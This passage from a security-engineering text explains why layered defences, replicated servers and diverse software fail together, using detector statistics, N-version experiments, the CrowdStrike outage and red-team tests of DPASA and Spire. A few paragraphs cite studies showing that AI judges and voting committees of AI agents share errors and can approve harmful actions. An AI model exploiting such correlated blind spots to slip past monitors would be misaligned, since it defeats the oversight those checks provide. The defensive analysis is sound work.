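Independent auditors have mainly examined plans, and a programme with a plan could still have a badly exposed policy engine. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Compliance* (2025) checked whether the department had produced the strategy, architecture and implementation plans that Congress required. The *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) from GAO, Congress's audit office, found that four of 24 business computing programmes had no plan to adopt zero trust by the 2027 deadline.

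The US Defense Department's testing office found that many of the department's digital modernisation projects had no test strategy, and recommended testing whether all of them could survive cyberattacks (Edwards, 2024, *DOD’s Annual Weapon Test Report Details Findings on Digital Modernization Efforts*).

The records company could collect better evidence about its own system while it installs the gateways. It could convert ten compartments first and give hired testers a technician's laptop in each half of the network. After two weeks, it could compare the two halves by how many records the testers reached, how soon staff noticed, and how long the testers kept their access after staff disabled the account. A second team could start with a copy of a signing key to show how much the company would lose if the sign-in service failed.

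## Layers of defence that can fail together

Testers who start with a technician's laptop at the records company would face the gateway, which checks each request, and the monitoring software, which counts the records they open. The company could also add a second monitoring product from another supplier. *Defence in depth* means arranging defences so that an attack must defeat all of them to succeed.

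People usually justify layered defences by multiplying miss rates. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, together they should miss only 10% × 10% = 1%. A third detector of the same quality should reduce that to 0.1%. By this reasoning, combining three mediocre products produces an excellent defence.

This is correct only if the misses are *independent*, meaning that an attack that gets past one detector is no more likely than any other attack to get past the next. Otherwise, engineers have to measure what share of the attacks that get past one detector also get past the other. If it is 60%, the pair misses 6% of all attacks. A supplier can find the 10% by testing its own product, but finding the 60% requires testing both products on the same attacks.

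Two teams can work independently and still write programs that fail on the same inputs. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, warn against confusing independent work with independent failure. Buyers may make this mistake when their two suppliers have nothing to do with each other.

### Why separate detectors miss the same attacks

Littlewood and Strigini took a formula from research on software reliability and applied it to intrusion detectors. Let *x* be one specific attack, described in full detail, including conditions such as how busy the network is. Detector 1 misses it with probability θ₁(x) and detector 2 with probability θ₂(x). The next attack will be *x* with probability P(x). Each detector's overall miss rate is an average over all possible attacks:

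Q₁ = Σ P(x) θ₁(x) and Q₂ = Σ P(x) θ₂(x)

Suppose the engineers run the detectors on separate machines, so that neither affects how the other handles a given attack. Both then miss attack *x* with probability θ₁(x) × θ₂(x), and the chance that both miss the next attack is the average of that product:

P(both miss) = Σ P(x) θ₁(x) θ₂(x)

The *covariance* of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Rearranging that definition gives

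P(both miss) = Q₁Q₂ + cov(θ₁, θ₂)

If two detectors failed independently, the probability that both miss an attack would be Q₁Q₂, the product of their individual probabilities of missing it. The actual probability is this product plus a covariance, which is positive when attacks that get past one detector also tend to get past the other, and negative when each detector is strong where the other is weak. Detectors that never influence each other can still fail together, because some attacks are hard for both. Littlewood and Strigini report that the covariance was far larger than the product in some software experiments.

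Here is an example with two detectors that have the same strengths and weaknesses:

| Type of attack | Share of attacks | Each detector misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Hard | 10% | 55% | 30.25% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 3.25% |

Each detector misses 10% overall, since 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%. If their misses were independent, 1% would get past both. The true figure is 0.9 × 0.25% + 0.1 × 30.25% = 3.25%, and the covariance accounts for the extra 2.25 percentage points.

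The 3.25% figure holds only if attackers keep sending nine easy attacks for every hard one. An attacker who has studied the detectors sends only hard ones and gets past both about 30% of the time, which is 30 times what the multiplication predicted.

Now suppose the company replaces one detector with another that misses 10% of easy attacks and 10% of hard ones. Tested alone, the new detector is no better than the old one. But the pair now misses only 0.9 × 5% × 10% + 0.1 × 55% × 10% = 1% of attacks, because the new detector's miss rate doesn't vary with difficulty and the covariance is therefore zero. If an attacker sends only hard attacks, the pair misses 5.5%, which is much better than the earlier 30% but still more than five times the average. So even a pair of detectors that passes a test for independence on ordinary attacks can do worse against an attacker who chooses which kind of attack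 to send.

Some security engineers object to using probabilities because attackers act on purpose. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the system's owner doesn't know what is coming, even if the attacker does, and that probability is the right way to describe the owner's uncertainty. This is a fair defence of the method, but it gives the company no reason to expect next year's attackers to behave like this year's. An engineer who reports only the 3.25% leaves out the figure that matters most against a skilled attacker. Littlewood and Strigini call for tests that give a separate miss rate for each type of attack.

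Even the 30% could be too low, because it assumes that the detectors miss hard attacks independently. Suppose instead that each detector always misses certain hard attacks and always catches the rest. Each misses 55% of them, so the share that both miss could be anywhere from 10% to 55%. An attacker who finds one attack that both miss can reuse it and get through every time.

### Attackers who keep trying

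A low miss rate per attack may still leave a company with a high chance of a breach over a year. Lohn (2019), in *Defense in Depth*, works out how high under simple assumptions. There are *n* defences, and each fails against a given attempt with probability *p*. If they fail independently, one attempt defeats them all with probability pⁿ. If the attempts are independent too, all *N* of them fail with probability (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

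L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

If three defences each miss 10% of attempts, and they fail independently, a single attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

The formula also gives defenders some grounds for optimism, because a fourth defence of the same quality reduces the 63% to about 10%, and a fifth reduces it to 1%. Each added defence offsets a tenfold increase in attempts. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2025) considers AI systems that might make huge numbers of varied attempts, and concludes that small increases in the number or quality of defences can offset exponential growth in attacks.

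This conclusion holds only if the defences are independent. To allow for overlap, Lohn multiplies the joint miss rate by a factor *f* for every defence after the first. In the example with two similar detectors, *f* is 3.25. If the same factor applied to a third detector, a single attempt would succeed about 1.1% of the time instead of 0.1%, and 1,000 attempts would be almost certain to include a success. Overlap among the attempts, by contrast, helps the defender, because copies of one attack mostly fail together.

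A patient attacker may also be able to work on one defence at a time. Suppose that once the attacker has learned to beat a defence, it stays beaten. Lohn's formula for the expected number of failed attempts is then

n(1 − p) / p

With three defences and *p* = 0.1, that comes to 27. An attacker who learned nothing and had to beat all three at once would need about 1,000 attempts on average. Layered defences are therefore much weaker if an attacker can practise on each layer separately.

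But each failed attempt gives defenders a chance to notice the attacker. If that chance is 5%, the attacker has about a 25% chance (0.95^27) of staying hidden through 27 failures. Lohn calculates that 15 defences, each taking 20 attempts to break and each attempt carrying a 5% risk of exposure, would keep the chance of a breach below 5% even against 100,000 separate attackers. This assumes that staff repair every broken defence whenever they discover an attacker. It also assumes that the 15 defences don't share a weakness, and a company would struggle to find 15 that don't rely on the same sign-in service.

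### Making defences differ

Littlewood and Strigini describe three ways to reduce the overlap. They call the simplest one *separation*, which means keeping two defences away from causes that could defeat both. Engineers give them separate power supplies, buildings and programmers. At best, separation makes their failures independent, but it usually falls short of that because the defences still face the same attacks.

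Separation also protects against only some threats. The internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find websites, are in different parts of the world. A fire at one site won't spread to the others, and someone who had to guess a different password for each would have 13 times as much work. But an attacker who found a flaw in software that all 13 used could attack them all with little extra effort. If one captured server could corrupt the others, having 13 would make the system less secure, because the attacker could start with the weakest.

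*Forced diversity* means requiring the defences to differ. A manager might have two teams write their programs with different algorithms, hoping that they will make mistakes on different parts of the problem. In principle, the programs could then fail together less often than if their failures were independent, but nobody can say in advance how much less often.

*Tailored diversity* goes further and chooses each defence to be strong against whatever is most likely to get past the others. Suppose the company finds a detector that misses 11% of easy attacks but only 1% of hard ones. Its overall miss rate is still 10%, the same as the other candidates in the example:

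| Partner for the original detector | Both miss, usual mix | Both miss, easy attacks | Both miss, hard attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 5% of easy, 55% of hard | 3.25% | 0.25% | 30% |
| Misses 10% of each | 1% | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Misses 11% of easy, 1% of hard | 0.55% | 0.55% | 0.55% |

With the tailored partner, an attacker gains nothing by switching from one type to the other. The figures still assume that the two detectors miss attacks independently within each type. Littlewood and Strigini give an upper limit that doesn't need this assumption. For each type, the pair can miss no more than its better detector misses alone. For the tailored pair that limit is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 1% = 4.6%. For the two similar detectors it is 10%, so without evidence about how much their misses overlap, the company couldn't claim that the second one had helped.

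Tailoring requires knowing well what each defence misses, and that knowledge is scarce. Strigini (2007), in *Achieving effective diversity between redundant software-based components*, says that every experiment had found some benefit from diversity, but that the evidence was too thin to support general rules about which differences help most. The aims can also conflict. If one team finds a mistake in the specification, its manager will want to tell the other team, and the correction may pass on the first team's way of looking at the problem, including its blind spots. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because it wanted its developers to talk freely. A team made to use unfamiliar tools may also write a worse program, which could cancel out the benefit of diversity.

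### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The best-known test of independence is a 1980s experiment that Knight and Leveson reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to write the same program without discussing it. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were testing *N-version programming*, which means running several independently written versions of a program side by side and accepting the majority's answer.

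Knight and Leveson accepted each of the 27 programs only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran each one on a million more and compared its results with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. On two of those tests, eight programs failed at once.

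The students had made similar mistakes in similar places. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but goes wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student handled an angle of zero but forgot about 180 degrees. In early analysis, the shared faults all turned up at both universities. The student with the most experience of this kind of software made several of them too.

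Groups of three programs that followed the majority were still ten times as reliable, on average, as single programs, according to *Diversity*, a short history of the field by the Centre for Software Reliability. So the experiment supports redundancy, even though it counts against multiplying the failure probabilities. It covered only one problem, with short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs.

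Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many made the same mistake, computing the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the language or the model often made no difference. When two programs in different languages both had failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs more than half the time.

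Taking the majority of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of all possible groups of three never failed. The worst groups, however, failed 419 times because at least two of their members shared the circle mistake. For a missile system facing random data, 419 failures in a million may be tolerable. But an attacker who knew about the mistake would need only one of those 419 inputs and could use it repeatedly. AI systems that act as checkers can have the same weakness. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found that AI models judging the same proposed actions make overlapping errors far more often than they would if their errors were independent.

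### Combining antivirus engines

A test of antivirus products is closer to the records company's situation, since the company could easily buy two of them. In *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines*, Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues (2009) tested 32 antivirus engines on 1,599 malicious programs that honeypots had collected over 178 days in 2008. They submitted each program through VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many products at once, and resubmitted it daily for about a month to see whether the results changed.

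Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2012), in *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security*, analysed the same data in more detail. They left out the six worst engines, which had each missed more than 10%, so that bad products wouldn't exaggerate the benefit of adding a second one. None of the remaining 26 caught every program on every day. They then examined every possible group of engines, first treating a single alarm as enough and then requiring a majority:

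| Engines in the group | Groups that caught everything, one alarm enough | Groups that caught everything, majority needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% (80 of 325) | – |
| 3 | 52% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 87% | 4.9% |
| 15 | 100% | 5.3% |

On average, a pair of antivirus engines missed roughly a tenth as much malware as a single engine. If each engine missed 1% and their failures were independent, a pair would miss a hundredth as much as one engine. A second engine also shortens the time a company is exposed to new malware, because only the faster of the two suppliers has to recognise it.

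The majority column shows that requiring engines to agree, which a company might do to reduce false alarms, loses most of the benefit of using several. Adding more engines doesn't restore it. Bishop and colleagues could not measure false alarms, because every file in their collection was malicious. At the records company, two detectors that each flag 0.1% of a million harmless events a day could together produce up to 2,000 false alerts.

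In *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?*, Cukier, Gashi and colleagues (2013) repeated the study with 42 engines and 922 programs collected in August 2012. Again no engine caught everything, although the best missed only about one submission in 20,000. They found the benefits of diversity broadly consistent with the earlier results.

These studies support buying a second engine, but "caught everything" is a weaker result than it appears. Many of the 1,599 programs were near-copies, since some malware rewrites itself each time it spreads. Gashi and colleagues sorted 1,054 of the 1,599 into 81 families. VirusTotal also passes on the samples that engines miss, so the suppliers were not working independently. The tests covered the part of each product that recognises known malware, but not the part that watches how a program behaves. The results also went out of date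 quickly. One engine stopped detecting 586 programs that it had previously caught, perhaps after its supplier changed its rules.

Above all, honeypots mostly collect malware that spreads indiscriminately. Someone planning to attack the records company can buy the same two products, test a new program against both, and alter it until neither detects it. The company's products will then miss that program every time, even if they detected all the malware of 2008. The second engine still makes the attacker's work harder, and it may stop attackers who don't bother to test. But the company can't use the study's percentages as a limit on what a determined attacker will achieve.

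### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

A *common cause* is one flaw, credential, supplier or event that defeats several defences together. Suppose three layers each have an independent 1% chance of failing, so that all three fail one time in a million. If there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance that a faulty update from a shared supplier disables all of them, the chance that all three fail rises to about 1 in 1,000. Adding a fourth layer that takes the same updates would barely reduce that chance.

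Sometimes the common cause is a defence itself. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike updated its Falcon software, which watches for attacks on customers' computers. The update contained new detection rules that referred to 21 pieces of information, but the software on Windows machines supplied only 20. When it tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of the memory that held them. The error crashed the machines because part of Falcon runs inside the Windows kernel, where such an error stops the whole computer.

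CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, by Microsoft's estimate. Many kept crashing on restart and could not download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment, although no attacker was involved.

If the records company had run Falcon on Windows servers throughout its system, all 20 compartments could have gone down that morning, along with the sign-in service and the machines that staff needed for the repair. The isolation between compartments would have held and no records would have leaked, but no clinic could have opened a record. The compartments had separate credentials but shared a supplier with permission to change software on all of them. An attacker who took control of that supplier's update system could use the same permission, and might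 prefer to read the records quietly rather than crash anything.

Buying a second product does not automatically solve this. If every machine runs both products, a bad update from either supplier stops every machine. With a 1% yearly chance of such an update from each supplier, the company faces about a 2% yearly chance of every machine stopping, twice the chance with one product. If half the compartments run one product and half run the other, a bad update is just as likely, but it stops only the ten compartments that run that product. Each compartment then has only one detector, however, so the choice depends on whether the company is more worried about missed attacks or about a crash.

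It could also install each update in one compartment first and wait a few hours before sending it to the rest. CrowdStrike began releasing this kind of update in stages after the incident. During the wait, however, the other 19 compartments lack the newest detection rules, and a malicious update could be written to do nothing until it had reached all of them.

### A second channel that may be perfect

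Multiplication needs much less evidence about overlap for one kind of pair, which Bev Littlewood and John Rushby described in a 2011 paper, *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. A *channel* is a system that can prevent the harm without help from the other. One channel is complicated, and engineers estimate how often it fails. The other is so simple that it may contain no faults, and engineers estimate the probability that it is *imperfect*, meaning that it would fail on some input.

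Let *p* be the chance that the complicated channel fails on the next attack, and *q* the chance that the simple one is imperfect. If the simple channel is perfect, the pair cannot fail. If it is imperfect, assume the worst, namely that it fails whenever the complicated one does. Then

P(both fail) ≤ p × q

Nobody has to estimate how often the two channels fail on the same attack, because the worst case already covers it. Whether the simple channel contains a fault is fixed by its design, so for a given value of *p* it doesn't affect whether the complicated channel fails on the next attack.

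The engineers' doubts about *p* and *q* may still be connected. For instance, both development teams may have worked from the same mistaken specification, which would make the true values of both worse than expected. Littlewood and Rushby suggest adding a separate probability for such shared mistakes to the product.

At the records company, the complicated channel could be the monitoring software, which misses 10% of attempts to copy records in bulk. The simple channel could be a small program in front of each database that refuses to give any account more than 500 records a day. If the engineers estimate a 2% chance that this program has a flaw, the chance that an attempt gets past both channels is at most 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2%.

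An adaptive attacker who finds a reliable way past the monitoring software makes *p* equal to 1, which raises the limit from 0.2% to 2%. The limit then stays at 2% however often the attacker tries, because a program with no flaw blocks every attempt. With the three ordinary detectors, by contrast, the chance of a breach was 63% after 1,000 attempts and would keep rising.

The 2%, though, is the chance that the program has a flaw, not the share of attacks that succeed, so it differs from a detector's miss rate. A persistent attacker who found the flaw could use it every time, in all 20 compartments if they run the same program. In effect, the engineers have made a prevention claim about a small program and attached a probability to it.

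They also need a reason for choosing 2%. Passing many tests makes a flaw less likely but can't rule one out. A mathematical proof like seL4's is better evidence, though it too depends on assumptions. A program can meet its specification perfectly and still not prevent the harm. An attacker with 30 stolen accounts could take 15,000 records a day without exceeding the cap, and one with an administrator's account could raise it.

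## Systems that keep working with some parts breached

The records company's argument has always required that no attacker ever breaches its sign-in service. The company could try to weaken that requirement by running the service on four machines, or *replicas*, which all process every request and check each other's work. It could then claim that the service stays correct while an attacker controls any one of them. Intrusion-tolerance claims are usually of this kind, with the system working correctly while at most *f* of its *n* parts are compromised.

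### Why three replicas are too few

Replicas must process requests in the same order. Suppose a technician and a thief each ask the sign-in service to register a phone for the technician's account, and only the first request takes effect. If the replicas process the two requests in different orders, some of them will accept the thief's phone.

An attacker controls C, one of three replicas A, B and C, and tells A that the technician came first and B that the thief did. A and B could expose the lie by comparing the messages they received, but messages between them may be slow. They can't wait forever, because a silent replica may have crashed. To keep the service running when one replica is silent, each must act once one other replica agrees with it. C agrees with both, so A registers the technician's phone and B registers the thief's.

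With a fourth replica, D, the service can require three supporters for every decision and still reach decisions when one replica is silent. Any two groups of three replicas share at least two members. At most one replica is captured, so at least one of the shared members is sound. A sound replica supports only one order, so two different orders cannot both get three supporters.

The same reasoning gives the general rule. The service can wait for only *n* − *f* replicas, since *f* may never answer. Two groups of that size share at least *n* − 2*f* members, and this overlap must contain more than *f* replicas so that at least one is sound:

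n − 2f ≥ f + 1, and therefore n ≥ 3f + 1

Tolerating two captured replicas takes seven machines, and tolerating three takes ten.

Engineers call a part *Byzantine* if it may do anything at all, including telling different lies to different listeners. The number of replicas they need depends on what else they assume. Hammar and Stadler, in *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control*, list the limits that earlier researchers proved:

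| What a faulty part can do | Message delays | Replicas needed | For f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only crash | Sometimes unpredictable | 2f + 1 | 3 |
| Anything | Sometimes unpredictable | 3f + 1 | 4 |
| Anything, except that a trusted component inside it can only crash | Sometimes unpredictable | 2f + 1 | 3 |
| Anything | Always below a known limit | 2f + 1 | 3 |

The design in the third row needs one fewer machine, but it relies on a prevention claim that no attacker will ever control the trusted components. SRI's web server similarly needed only a majority of its servers to be sound, because its designers trusted the proxy that compared the answers.

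### Splitting a key among the replicas

Agreement among replicas does not protect secrets, since an attacker could steal the sign-in service's signing key from any replica that holds it. *Secret sharing*, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, splits a key into shares so that no single share reveals anything about the key.

A small version uses only the numbers 0 to 10, starting again from 0 after 10. The key is 7. Software picks a random number, say 3, and gives replica *x* the value of 7 + 3*x*, so the four shares are 10, 2, 5 and 8. A thief who steals the first share learns that the key plus the random number makes 10. Every possible key fits that, each with a different random number, so the thief knows no more about the key than before. But a thief with the first two shares can calculate that they differ by 3, the random number, and that the key is 10 − 3 = 7.

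The shares are points on a straight line, and two points determine a line. To protect a key against *f* stolen shares, the software uses a curve that takes *f* + 1 points to determine. A captured replica can also submit a false share, but if only one of four shares is false, any line through three of them must be the right one, because at least two of the three are genuine.

If the replicas assembled the key on one machine to sign something, an attacker on that machine could steal it. Cryptographers avoid this with signature schemes in which each replica uses its own share of the key to produce part of a signature, and the parts combine into a valid one. Patient records are harder to protect this way because a doctor has to read them on a screen, and an attacker who controls the doctor's computer can read them too.

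### When one flaw captures all four

The proof behind the 3*f* + 1 rule applies only if an attacker captures at most *f* replicas. It gives no reason to expect the attacker to stop there. If the four replicas run identical software, one flaw can let an attacker capture all four within seconds.

Hammar and Stadler's design explicitly assumes that the compromise of each machine is statistically independent of the others, because the machines are in different places and run varied software. The covariance formula for detectors shows why varied software may not ensure independence, since some attacks are hard for every version to withstand.

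The same difficulty arises when people apply these thresholds to committees of AI agents that vote on whether to allow an action. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) argues that using agents with different providers or prompts doesn't prove that they err independently, because they may share training data, documents or tools. Even quite different models can fail together if they all read the same corrupted database, according to *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026). The committee can then approve something harmful even though no attacker has captured any of the agents and every member follows the voting rules.

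For ordinary servers, the operating system is an obvious place to look for shared flaws. In *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (2011), Garcia, Bessani and colleagues examined about 15 years of reports on 11 operating systems in the US National Vulnerability Database and counted the flaws that appeared in more than one system. Several combinations of systems had few flaws in common. In a longer version, *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (2014), they concluded that choosing systems carefully can avoid shared flaws or make them much rarer.

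This is good evidence for using different, carefully chosen operating systems. Two systems that use the same networking code may share flaws in that code. Garcia and colleagues acknowledged that the database has drawbacks as a basis for firm conclusions. One difficulty is that it lists only flaws that somebody found and reported, and a capable attacker may use one that isn't listed. The count also doesn't cover an administrator's password that works on all four machines.

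An attacker can also use a different flaw against each replica. Diversity with *f* = 1 forces the attacker to find two working methods instead of one, which is useful when each takes months. But if AI tools cut the work of finding each method to a tenth, finding two will take a fifth of the work that one used to. There is little direct evidence yet on how far AI has changed the balance between attackers and defenders. Defenders can use the same tools to find and fix shared flaws, and *PatchyBFT* (2026) uses language models to make replicas differ. But in the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment, programs written by different AI models in different languages often contained the same mistake.

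### DPASA's case for a military system

Few engineers have written out a complete argument for *f* of *n* and then let attackers test it. In 2002 DARPA challenged researchers to take an existing military information system and make it survive 12 hours of sustained attack by a "class A" red team, one as skilled as a nation state's hackers. A group led by BBN Technologies took up the challenge in a project called DPASA, which cost 11 million dollars over two and a half years, according to Sanders (2007) in *Probabilistic Validation of Computer System Security*.

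The system passed information between military users, who could publish items, subscribe to them or search for them. *Generating Policies for Defense in Depth* (Rubel, Ihde and colleagues, 2005) describes how the group rebuilt the system's core as four *quads*, each a set of machines that could do the whole job. The quads ran different mixtures of operating systems to make shared failures less likely. Users' machines could reach each quad only through a proxy at its edge, and even a captured proxy had no direct route to the machine that managed the quad.

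DARPA's requirements included these numbers:

- The system keeps 100% of its critical functions under attack by a red team that has had three months to plan.
- It detects 95% of large-scale attacks within 10 minutes and 99% within four hours, with a false-alarm rate below 1%.
- It stops 95% of attacks from reaching their goals for 12 hours.
- It reduces the number of low-level alerts by a factor of 1,000.

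The group drew its argument as a graph, with the claim that the system meets its survivability requirements at the top. Below it are claims that the system handles authorised requests correctly, rejects unauthorised ones and keeps confidential information secret. These claims depend on a computer simulation of the design, and the simulation depends on dozens of assumptions about the components and the attackers, each with its own supporting arguments.

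One branch concerns private keys, which users kept on tamperproof cards. The keys stay secret if nobody can guess them, take them off the card, or misuse them through a program that has access to the card. The last condition requires that no attacker compromises that program. Another branch assumes that the switches for isolating a quad never fail or fall to an attacker, on the grounds that their circuits are hard-wired and electrically isolated. The graph also lists "Absence of Insider Threat", so the argument, which was designed for a nation state's hackers, would not cover attacks by insiders.

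The simulation modelled the effects of attacks rather than particular attacks. An attacker took a random time to discover a flaw and a further random time to exploit it, then used the captured machine to attack others. Sensors on a captured machine detected nothing. The defenders could restart a program, reboot a machine or isolate it permanently. The parameter *p*common represented common-mode failure, in which one flaw works against several parts. The group based its parameters partly on a public database of vulnerabilities and varied them over the ranges it thought plausible.

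Sanders reports results for 16 configurations, which differed in how many operating systems they used and how many of those confined each program to its own domain. Between 52% and 94% of users' attempts to publish succeeded, depending on the configuration and the type of attack. An item that fails once may get through on a second attempt. Sanders considered such simulations reliable for comparing designs, but described the accuracy of the absolute numbers as "Unknown".

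The group next worked backwards from seven goals an attacker might have, such as stopping users from publishing or reading secret data. For each goal they listed the steps that would achieve it, and then used software to extract the *minimal attacks*, sets of steps in which every step is necessary. The software found 216 across the seven goals, including 54 for preventing users from publishing. Schantz and Hugues (2006), in *Balancing Cost and Assurance in System Development*, say the group looked for at least two overlapping defences on each attack path. This rule is easy to check, but it covers only attack paths that somebody thought of, and one flaw may defeat both defences.

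The access rules were hard to write because allowing one program to contact another could mean changing almost a dozen policies, and the system had more than 570 such connections. Rubel and colleagues had different people write the policies for different layers, so that one person's hidden assumption would not weaken them all. Software developers then found misconfigurations with the help of checking tools. All but one of the layers still took their addresses and port numbers from a single master file, which prevented simple mismatches but could have spread a mistake to several layers at once.

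In March 2005 two red teams attacked the finished system at Rome Labs, a US Air Force research site. They started from advantaged positions, but Rubel and colleagues report that the system withstood sustained attack.

That is a better result than most security arguments have, but it doesn't establish DARPA's percentages. To be 95% confident that the system stops at least 95% of attacks, the group would have needed to see 59 independent attacks all fail (0.95^59 is just under 0.05). Attempts by the same team in the same week are not independent. Sanders himself gave small samples as the reason red teams can find problems but can't measure security.

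### Attacks on a power-grid controller

Power companies monitor and operate their equipment through *SCADA* (supervisory control and data acquisition) systems, in which a central server collects readings and sends commands to circuit breakers. Spire, a system developed by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and two companies, replaces that server with several replicas. In a later test, attackers were given access to one of the replicas.

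*Deploying Intrusion-Tolerant SCADA for the Power Grid* (Babay, Schultz and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2017 test at a US national laboratory. A red team from Sandia National Laboratories first attacked a commercial SCADA system set up following NIST's recommended practices. Starting from the office network, the team got past a firewall within hours and took control of the device that operates the breakers.

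Spire had four replicas, enough to tolerate one intrusion, and the red team never disrupted its service. After a couple of hours on the office network, the team still could not see Spire and asked for access to its operating network. Two days of attacks from there also failed. On the third day, the researchers gave the team Spire's source code and access to one replica, and eventually full administrative control of that replica. The team shut down the replica's communications, which had no effect on the service. It also added an exploit to the replica's software, but the vulnerable code was switched off in the mode Spire was using.

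In the comparison, Spire was much harder to attack than the commercial system, but agreement among replicas accounts for only part of the difference. Babay and colleagues credit much of it to ordinary network settings, such as fixed lists of which machine may use which address and port. They think that without these settings, the red team could probably have at least blocked the service, even without attacking the replicas' software. They also accept that the team might have succeeded with more time.

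The red team was never given a second replica, so the test did not exceed the number of breached replicas that the design tolerates. Spire's compiler randomly rearranged each replica's copy of the program, so an exploit for one copy was very unlikely to work on another. But all four replicas ran the same Linux-based operating system, and an unknown flaw in it could have given the attacker all of them. The researchers chose a minimal, up-to-date version to make this less likely. The replicas also communicated with the device that operated the breakers through a single proxy, much like the one in SRI's web server. An attacker who captured the proxy could presumably have sent the device false commands.

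In early 2018 the researchers installed Spire in a disused power plant that was still connected to the grid. It ran with six replicas for six days and controlled three real breakers. It had no adverse effect on the plant's other systems and displayed changes faster than the plant's commercial system. The trial showed that replicas can agree fast enough for this work, although nobody attacked the system while it ran.

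### Running out of sound replicas

A system that tolerates one captured replica can still fail if an attacker captures a second before the first is repaired. Suppose the attacker works on all four of the records company's sign-in replicas at once, and each takes 100 days to capture on average, with the same chance of capture each day. On average, the first falls after about 25 days and the second about 33 days later. Without repairs, the service fails after about 58 days, sooner than the 100 days a single machine would have lasted.

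Paulo Sousa, Nuno Neves and Paulo Veríssimo called this problem *exhaustion* in a 2005 paper, *How Resilient Are Distributed f Fault/Intrusion-Tolerant Systems?* A common response is *proactive recovery*, in which every replica regularly returns to a known clean state whether or not anyone suspects a breach. If the company renews all four replicas every night, the attacker has to capture two on the same day. The chance of that is about 0.06% each day, so the service would last about 1,700 days on average.

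This calculation assumes that the attacker starts from nothing each morning. If the old flaw is still there, the attacker can return within seconds, so Spire gives each renewed replica a newly rearranged copy of the program. The calculation also assumes that breaches are spread evenly over time. Hiroshima University's *Evaluating systems that keep running under attack* describes research showing that attacks arrive in bursts, and that risk estimates are inaccurate if they don't account for this. A burst may bring two breaches in one day even if the yearly total stays the same.

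Renewing all four replicas at once would interrupt the service, so engineers take them in turn. While *k* replicas are being renewed and *f* may be captured, the service can wait for only *n* − *f* − *k*. Repeating the overlap calculation gives

n ≥ 3f + 2k + 1

Spire needs six machines to keep working with one replica captured and another being renewed, so it had six in the power plant. In the red-team test it had only four, so that test didn't include automatic renewal.

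Many replication protocols make no assumption about how long a step takes, so they stay correct even when an attacker slows the network. Sousa and colleagues found that these protocols therefore can't guarantee that a renewal happens on time. An attacker who delays messages or interferes with a machine's clock can postpone the renewal and keep capturing replicas, so the number captured may exceed *f* even though every replica follows the schedule according to the information it has. They proposed giving each machine a small, protected component with its own reliable clock, which starts the renewal whatever the rest of the machine is doing. The system's security then also depends on that component.

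Hammar and Stadler renew machines mainly in response to alerts, since renewing healthy ones on a fixed schedule wastes time. When they ran ten types of intrusion against their system on an emulated network, it was available more of the time and cost less to run than earlier designs. Because their controller can miss an intrusion, the design also allows for a maximum time between renewals, so that intruders nobody has noticed are still removed. They assume that the attacker cannot enter the protected part of each machine where the controller and its sensors run.

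Replicas also need to renew their shares of a key, because a thief might copy one share this year and another next year. In the small example, the replicas can add 5*x* to their shares, which changes them from 10, 2, 5 and 8 to 4, 1, 9 and 6 but leaves the key at 7. A thief who combines replica 1's old share with replica 2's new one gets 8 instead of 7. Renewal works only if the replicas erase their old shares and no backup still holds them.

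If the records company ran four or six sign-in replicas, its security argument would assume that nobody breaches two of them between renewals, instead of assuming that nobody breaches one machine. The company would still need to protect any administrator's account that can change all the replicas, and the clean copy it uses to renew them. If an attacker alters that copy, each night's renewal installs the attacker's software on another replica.

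## Recovering a state that can be trusted

The sign-in replicas are not the only machines that staff may have to restore from a copy. The records company's argument includes the premise that they can return the whole system to a sound state. Six things have to be true for that:

1. A sound copy of the software and data exists.
2. Staff can tell it from copies that the attacker has tainted.
3. The tools they restore it with are sound too.
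4. The attacker no longer has access.
5. Staff have closed the way in.
6. All this happens within a stated time.

A company can do most of the recovery correctly and still fail. If staff restore a perfect backup and fix the original flaw but overlook an administrator account that the attacker created, the attacker still has access.

### Finding the last clean backup

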